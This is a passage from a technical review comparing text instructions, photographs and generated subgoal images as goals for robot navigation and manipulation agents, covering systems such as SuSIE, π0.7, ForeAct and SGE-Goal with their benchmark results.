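Categories are easiest, as expected, since any couch in the house satisfies a request for a couch, while a description or photograph refers to a particular one. Comparing descriptions with photographs is fairer, and the gap between them is usually about 2 points. AnyGoal's figures are the most precise because they come from over 800 searches for each form. The other three systems had only 278 searches across all kinds of goal, so even CGFM-Nav's 8-point advantage for descriptions could be chance.

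The ranking of goal types also changes with the pretrained model. Replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B lowered MSGNav's success rate by 12.5 points on photographs and 8.8 on descriptions, but did not change it on categories. Xiao and colleagues conclude that finding the object in a photograph depends more on matching fine visual detail. With GPT-4o, MSGNav found about as many objects from photographs as from descriptions, but it scored higher with photographs (42.6 against 33.4) on a measure that rewards short routes.

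In *AnyGoal*, most failures happened because a robot stopped in the wrong place. With two robots and the standard detector, this accounted for 1,008 of 1,257 failures, and in the rest the robots ran out of time. Recognising the target was therefore a bigger problem than exploring the house. Better general models are making the whole test easier. *NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra maps and notes from its earlier searches, and it found 83.7% of the targets across all three kinds of goal.

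### Using the goal as a reward

How an agent uses a goal can matter more than the goal's form. In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) studied this in three video games, with agents that learned from expert demonstrations. In one game, CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right during training, and the instruction was always "The goal is to collect the coin." At test time, the coin could be anywhere, so an agent that had learned to run to the right would often miss it.

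The instruction never changes in training, so a policy that receives it as input can ignore it. Kim and colleagues instead used CLIP to score how well the current view matches the instruction, and treated the score as a reward. The policy's input is the total reward it should still collect. At test time, this target starts high and falls by the reward received at each step. CLIP's score tends to rise as the agent approaches the coin, wherever the coin is, so the signal remains useful when the coin moves.

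They then built two versions that used an image of the goal in the test level. One received the image as a fixed input, and the other used the similarity between its current view and the image as its reward. In new levels of the three games, the text-reward agent did about as well as the image-reward agent and better than the fixed-input agent. It did so without a picture from the test level, which would often be unavailable in practice.

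The two reward-based agents are unusually comparable because both use CLIP and a similar policy. Their equal results suggest that text is enough when the goal is one distinctive object. The games are less informative about goals that need an exact arrangement. The text-reward agent scored only 63% of an expert's result in new CoinRun levels, or 72% after fine-tuning CLIP on the demonstrations.

The agent given the goal image as a fixed input apparently failed to use some of the information in it, as robot policies often do with instructions. It did worse in all three games than the agent that used the image as a reward. In CoinRun, a policy could fit every demonstration by running right, whatever the image showed.

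### What the comparisons leave unequal

Whoever makes a goal image of the finished scene has already solved the grounding problem by interpreting the task, finding the right objects and putting them in the right places. A robot given the image only has to reproduce what it shows, while a robot given a sentence must also interpret the task. In MUTEX, the images even came from the same workspace as the test, which Shah and colleagues list as a limitation.

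In a house search, a photograph provides less of the solution because it shows what the object looks like but not how to get there, and the robot may first see the object from another side. This fits the results, in which photographs beat descriptions by only about 2 points in AnyGoal, while goal images beat text by 11.5 points in simulated MUTEX. The systems differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would give a robot arm goal images with different objects of the same kind, or from another kitchen, and measure how much of the advantage over text remains.

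Whether the shortage of language labels makes a comparison unfair depends on the question. If the goal is to train the best robot from a fixed collection of recordings, it is a real advantage that goal images need no annotation. A test of which form is easier to learn from should use only recordings that have both a goal image and an instruction. Octo's result answers the first question. TRA comes closer to answering the second, although its pretrained text encoder has also learned from far more language than the robot data contain.

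Test goals can also differ from training goals more in one format than in the other. Khanna and colleagues reworded the descriptions in *GOAT-Bench* and added random noise to the photographs. The rewording lowered success for all three agents they compared, while the noise hardly affected the two that used learned policies. But noise leaves the object's outline and the camera angle unchanged, whereas rewording can replace every important word, so the result doesn't show that photographs are more robust in general. A photograph taken from another side of the object would be a fairer counterpart to a reworded description.

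The descriptions may also be poor. Khanna and colleagues used language models to generate theirs from lists of nearby objects, and one begins "Bookshelf that is located above the box and next to the container." A person would probably first say that the bookshelf is red, which the description doesn't mention until its second sentence. A low score on such goals partly reflects how the descriptions were written.

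Most of the robot experiments are also too small to detect moderate differences. If one form succeeds 65% of the time and the other 75%, it takes about 330 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Octo's instruction tests on the WidowX had 20 attempts, MUTEX had 50 per form on the real robot, and TRA had about 110. Attempts are easier to run in simulation, where MUTEX made 6,000 with each form, but those came from only three training runs and the reported margins were 6 to 8 points. A convincing comparison would need more training runs as well as more attempts.

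## What is gained by turning the sentence into a target state first?

An agent can also handle an instruction in two stages. A generator proposes a target state based on the current scene and the instruction, and a goal-conditioned policy then reaches that state without interpreting the words. The policy can learn from unlabelled recordings, while the generator can start from a model pretrained on internet pictures and captions. Robots built this way have often followed new instructions better than similar robots that act on the sentence directly, though part of the gain comes from giving the robot a target only a few seconds away. The design can also fail in a new way if the generator proposes the wrong target.

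### Choosing one target out of many

If the generator is p(g | s, ℓ) and the policy is π(a | s, g), the two together form a policy that follows instructions:

π(a | s, ℓ) = Σ_g p(g | s, ℓ) π(a | s, g).

In practice, the system draws one target g, pursues it for a while and may then draw another.

In the earlier grid example, the red block stood at b3, the blue at b1 and the green at b2, and the user wanted red left of blue. A good generator outputs (red a3, blue b1, green b2), which is one slide away. This target also specifies the green block's position, but that position is copied from the current scene, so it requires no extra slides. A poor generator might put the green block at c1, its position in the old photograph, and the policy would then make two needless slides.

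Colas and colleagues built such a system in 2020 for their simulated arm with three blocks. The arm first learned, without language, to reach all 35 configurations of the nine facts that describe the scene. It then received descriptions of the changes it had caused, drawn from 102 simple sentences such as "get red above green". A generator learned from these descriptions to propose final configurations for a given start and sentence. Random noise, an extra input, lets it propose a different target each time.

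On average, the training data contained only 3.4 of the 16.7 acceptable outcomes for a given starting state and sentence. But a hundred samples from the generator covered 97% of the acceptable outcomes, and 93% of individual samples were acceptable. For sentences left out of training, the figures were 99% and 90%. This is an easy case, since a target consists of nine yes-or-no facts that the designers chose in advance.

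The variety of targets lets the agent try another one when the first doesn't work. The arm carried out single instructions in 89% of cases at the first attempt and in 99% within five. It could also follow combined instructions by combining their sets of targets. "And" keeps the targets that both sets contain, "or" merges the sets, and "not" takes the reachable configurations outside a set. Success on combined instructions rose from 74% at the first attempt to 94% within five. Five independent attempts at 74% would have given 99.9%, so the remaining failures must share a cause. According to Colas and colleagues, the arm failed only when it had knocked the blocks out of reach.

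### Searching for a pose

A pretrained vision-language model can replace the labelled descriptions. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, worked with a simulated humanoid that stands near a box. They wrote 256 tasks, such as "headstand" and "sitting on top of a box". Their generator searches a library of 2.5 million configurations of the body and the box. For a text x, it looks for the configuration q with the highest score

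S(q, x) = ⅓ Σ_k f_image(render_k(q)) · f_text(x),

where render_k draws the scene from one of three viewpoints and the two functions f turn pictures and text into vectors. The image vectors don't depend on the text, so the system computes them once, in advance. It can then adjust the best 256 configurations to raise their scores further.

The three viewpoints prevent some mistakes. When the search used only the front view, it chose a pose for "holding a blue box" in which the box was far from the humanoid. Other poses looked right from the front, but the humanoid would have toppled over.

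The policy learned to reach configurations from the library through reinforcement learning and never received text. Cachet and colleagues compared it with a policy that received the text directly and earned reward for raising an approximation of the same vision-language model score. They trained one text policy on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, then did the reverse with a second. The two-stage agent earned a higher return on 205 of the 256 tasks. The return comes from the vision-language model's score, not human judgement, so both agents may have exploited quirks in the model.

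Cachet and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Millions of configurations are easy to generate as training goals, while someone has to write the texts, and distance to a known pose is a smoother reward than a score from a vision-language model. The result also depends on which poses are in the library, since the two-stage agent did worse than the text policy when the search could choose only among poses from random movements.

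This kind of search needs a simulator that can render every candidate. For a robot in someone's kitchen, editing the camera image is more practical.

### Drawing the next few seconds

Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023) introduced SuSIE, which turns the instruction into a subgoal image, in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*. They started with InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures according to written requests, and trained it further on 45,000 labelled robot recordings and 75,000 video clips of people handling objects, so that it draws the scene as it should look a short time later. A policy that takes no language input, trained on 60,000 robot recordings, then moves the robot towards the state in that image. After a fixed number of steps, the generator draws a new subgoal from the current camera view.

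The table gives percentage success rates on a real robot arm. The "sentence" policy has the same architecture as SuSIE's policy. RT-2-X is a VLA with 55 billion parameters that learned from over 1.1 million robot recordings. The "final photo" policy received a real photograph of the finished task.

| Tasks | Sentence | RT-2-X | Final photo | SuSIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and surroundings | 63 | 43 | 83 | 87 |
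| New background, slippery toy pepper | 20 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| New table surface, some new objects | 18 | 75 | 78 | 88 |

The sentence policy often reached for the wrong object when the requested one was new, because its training had not connected the new word to an object. RT-2-X could interpret the words but gripped imprecisely. The policy given a photo of the final result is the most informative comparison, because it had a perfect picture of the goal and no language to interpret, yet it almost never managed to grasp the pepper. Black and colleagues conclude that SuSIE's subgoals also help with precision, since they show intermediate poses such as the gripper closing around the pepper. A nearer target therefore explains part of SuSIE's success, whatever form the user's goal takes.

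*ForeAct* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects somewhat better. A vision-language model names the next subtask, and a generator draws the scene as it should look half a subtask's length later. The VLA π0 receives both the subtask and the picture. On 11 real tasks with several steps, π0 succeeded in 46.5% of attempts with only the overall instruction, 57.1% with the subtask in words, and 87.4% with the picture as well. Splitting the task up in words added about 11 points, and the picture added another 30. But the picture shows a nearer moment than the words describe, so its format may not account for all of the second gain. The training recordings also covered the same 11 tasks, so most of the improvement is in carrying out familiar tasks.

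### π0.7: pictures as an optional part of the prompt

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, is a policy with about 5 billion parameters that uses subgoal images in addition to language. Its prompt can contain the overall task, the next subtask, labels for the desired speed and quality, and up to three subgoal images, one for each camera. The front camera's image mostly shows where objects should go, and the wrist cameras' images show how the grippers should hold them.

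The generator starts from BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that can interpret, create and edit images. Given the current camera images and a subtask, it learns to generate the images the cameras would show at the end of that subtask. Its training data include robot recordings, first-person videos filmed by people, and general image-editing and video data. The developers found that the subgoal images were worse when the labels did not accurately mark where each subtask began and ended.

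When the robot runs, a second language-based policy or a person supplies the subtask. The generator produces new images whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed, whichever comes first. The robot keeps moving in the meantime.

During training, only 25% of the examples include subgoal images. A picture of the near future makes the action much easier to predict, because the policy only has to infer which movement connects two images. The policy learns so much faster from these examples that a small share is enough, and a larger share would presumably give it less practice at following language instructions. In 30% of the examples with images, the developers leave out the subtask text.

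Three-quarters of the real subgoal images come from up to four seconds ahead, and the rest from the end of the subtask. The developers also add generated images so that the policy learns to tolerate their flaws. This mixture lets the same policy run with or without images, and comparing those two modes is fairer than comparing two separately trained policies.

*π0.7* reports the following effects of adding generated images.

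| Test | Effect of the images |
|---|---|
| Unusual references, such as "the object I would use to eat soup" | Better |
| "Reverse Fridge to Microwave" | Critical for success |
| Folding laundry on a robot with no laundry data | Better |
| New kitchen tasks with step-by-step coaching | Better |
| New short tasks, such as spinning a desk fan | About the same |

In "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", the robot has to move food from the microwave to the fridge, but its training recordings only showed the opposite. A policy can therefore take the vision shortcut, recognising the scene and repeating the usual task. The image generator was trained on robot data with the same bias, but its pretraining on web images apparently helped it draw the unusual outcome. A policy that follows the resulting picture cannot repeat the usual task. π0.7 also did much better than earlier models on a second reversed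 task, putting rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish, but the paper does not say the images were decisive there.

The generator is nearly three times as large as the policy and has had far more training on images, so the robot gains a second model's knowledge along with the picture. These results therefore don't show that pictures are a better format than words. On the short tasks, where the policy could already interpret the instruction, the picture added little, which fits this reading.

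In the laundry test, target images also helped transfer a skill from one robot to another. The recordings of folding came from a smaller robot, and the generator had to draw plausible grasps for a larger one with different arms. With these images, the larger robot folded a shirt in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who were also folding a shirt with that robot for the first time, controlled it remotely and succeeded in 80.6% of attempts.

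The developers caution that they cannot be certain which tasks were new. They collected no recordings for the tasks they call unseen, but the dataset is so large that related movements may occur under another label or as part of another task. One test was loading an air fryer, and similar appliances appeared in human videos and in data from outside the company. Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unseen ones. The results on unseen tasks may therefore reflect recombining known skills more than acquiring new ones. The developers argue that recombination is what matters in practice.

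### SGE-Goal: what makes a picture useful

Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, kept the policy fixed and changed only the generator. Their own generator, SGE-Goal, works in three steps:

1. Pretrained detectors find the object that the instruction refers to and mark the area it occupies.
2. A fine-tuned image model marks the area where the object should end up.
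3. A second fine-tuned model draws the finished scene. Its training penalises any change outside the two marked areas.

For a longer task, the system splits the instruction into single actions. The picture of each action's result then becomes the starting picture for the next action.

The main test used CALVIN, the simulated tabletop, and GR-MG, a published policy that takes both a goal image and a sentence. The table gives the percentage of chains the robot completed, by number of actions. FLUX.1 Kontext is the open image editor that this version of SGE-Goal builds on.

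| Goal input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGE-Goal image and text | 73.1 | 59.7 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro image and text | 63.3 | 36.9 | 18.1 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Unmodified FLUX.1 Kontext image and text | 50.3 | 28.6 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Text only | 59.0 | 37.8 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

For a single action, SGE-Goal's images worked almost as well as true images of the result, which gave a 73.6% success rate. The robot succeeded less often with the unmodified editor's images than with no image.

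Chatterjee and colleagues take the gap between the first and last rows as evidence that visual goals work better than text, in line with MUTEX's simulated results. But GR-MG was built to receive a goal image, so the text-only test removes an input it normally relies on. The results on long chains suggest that this matters. If each action in the text-only test succeeded independently 59% of the time, the robot would complete about 7% of five-action chains, but it completed only 0.2%. The same calculation for the unmodified editor gives 3.2%, close to the actual 2.6%. Lacking a goal image therefore seems to cause GR-MG problems beyond the difficulty of the individual instructions.

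Chatterjee and colleagues found similar evidence with a policy whose training was more balanced. They fine-tuned Octo on examples that had either a goal image or an instruction, with equal probability. Given a true image of the result, the policy succeeded in 36.2% of single actions with the image alone and in 50.1% when it also had the instruction. With images from nine generators, success ranged from 15.6% to 35.6% without the instruction, but only from 45.3% to 49.3% with it. The researchers conclude that this policy largely ignores the image once it has a correct instruction. They give no figure for the instruction alone, but a policy that ignores the image can't gain much from it. The 14-point lead for images with GR-MG may therefore depend as much on the GR-MG policy as on the form of the goal.

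The experiment gives stronger evidence about which qualities of a goal image matter. Chatterjee and colleagues scored the images on 15 qualities and compared how the nine generators ranked on each quality with how they ranked by success. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. With GR-MG, the correlation was 0.92 for changing the right object and 0.90 for putting it in the right final state, but only 0.25 for photorealism. Almost none of the images from Clover, a generator made for robots, counted as photorealistic, compared with 69% of Gemini's. For single actions, the robot succeeded in about 63% of attempts with either generator.

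Correctness doesn't explain everything, though. SGE-Goal changed the right object in 36.1% of its pictures and Gemini in 35.0%, and the two were just as close on the final state. Yet with five actions, SGE-Goal led Gemini by 30.9% to 4.4%. Unwanted changes elsewhere in the scene probably help explain this gap, since each picture in a chain carries over the flaws of the one before. The correlation between unrelated colour changes, one such flaw, and success had a magnitude of 0.78.

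SGE-Goal also had the advantage of training on CALVIN images, but that training alone was not enough. When the researchers fine-tuned the same editor on the same data without the marked areas, the robot completed 50.7% of single actions and 1.1% of five-action chains.

On SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator designed to predict results on a real robot arm, Gemini had the highest success rate at 12.5%, followed by the better version of SGE-Goal at 10.4%. Each rate comes from 96 attempts, so the difference is two successes.

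### What the extra stage costs

The policy no longer has to interpret the instruction, so the system's ability to follow new instructions depends mostly on the generator, and therefore on its pretraining. When Black and colleagues trained SuSIE's image model from random weights, its pictures were consistently poor. When they kept the pretraining but left out the videos of people, success on the two pepper tasks fell from 50% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues tested their generator on 50 scenes with a new task or new surroundings. It drew a correct step towards the goal in 88% of them, but in none when it had not been pretrained on robot recordings.

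The policy still has to reach the state shown in the generated image. Black and colleagues found that the policy was often the weaker part, and that the generator cannot adjust to the policy's limits because the two are trained separately. Unfamiliar surroundings can also affect both the generator and the policy. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that this makes models that predict an image and then act on it more vulnerable to such surroundings.

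Failures become easier to diagnose, because an engineer can inspect the target to see whether the generator produced a wrong one or the policy failed to reach a correct one. Cachet and colleagues' best target poses scored 0.632 on average, while agents trained separately for each task reached 0.620 at best. Their two-stage agent would thus have beaten these specialists if its policy had reached the poses accurately. SGE-Goal's intermediate steps help locate errors more precisely. In one failure, the detectors marked a yellow pepper instead of a yellow duck hidden in a box. In another, the second step placed a fork on a pot, although the instruction asked for it to the left of the pot.

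A single picture also over-specifies the goal again, because the generator has to commit to one outcome even if the user would accept many. Frequently regenerating the picture reduces this problem, since each new one starts from the current scene. SuSIE's policy also coped fairly well with background objects the generator had invented, apparently because it attended mainly to the gripper and the target object. Instructions without a final state remain a problem, which is why Cachet and colleagues exclude juggling and cycling. A series of subgoal images could in principle guide such movements, if the generator could determine which part of the movement came next.

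Errors accumulate when the generator works from its own images, as SGE-Goal does in long chains. SuSIE and π0.7 work from the current camera view instead, so they can take a dropped object into account. The low score of SuSIE's generator in the CALVIN comparison, 1.0% for five actions, is therefore weak evidence about SuSIE as a whole. Chatterjee and colleagues had it generate one image per action, but it was designed to generate images of the near future repeatedly.

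Redrawing is practical only if it is fast. The table shows how long each system takes to produce a target. An H100 is a much more powerful processor than an A10G.

| System | Time per target | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Cachet and colleagues, search only | 0.03 s | Not comparable |
| The same, with adjustment and a final check | 24 s | Not comparable |
| ForeAct | 0.33 s | One H100 |
| π0.7 | 1.25 s | Four H100s |
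| SGE-Goal | 10.6 s | One A10G |

π0.7 needs at most 0.13 seconds to compute its next movements, so its generator takes about ten times as long as the policy. The robot can hide this delay by continuing towards the previous subgoal. On the hardware in the table, SGE-Goal could not keep to π0.7's four-second schedule, and a five-action task would require almost a minute of drawing.
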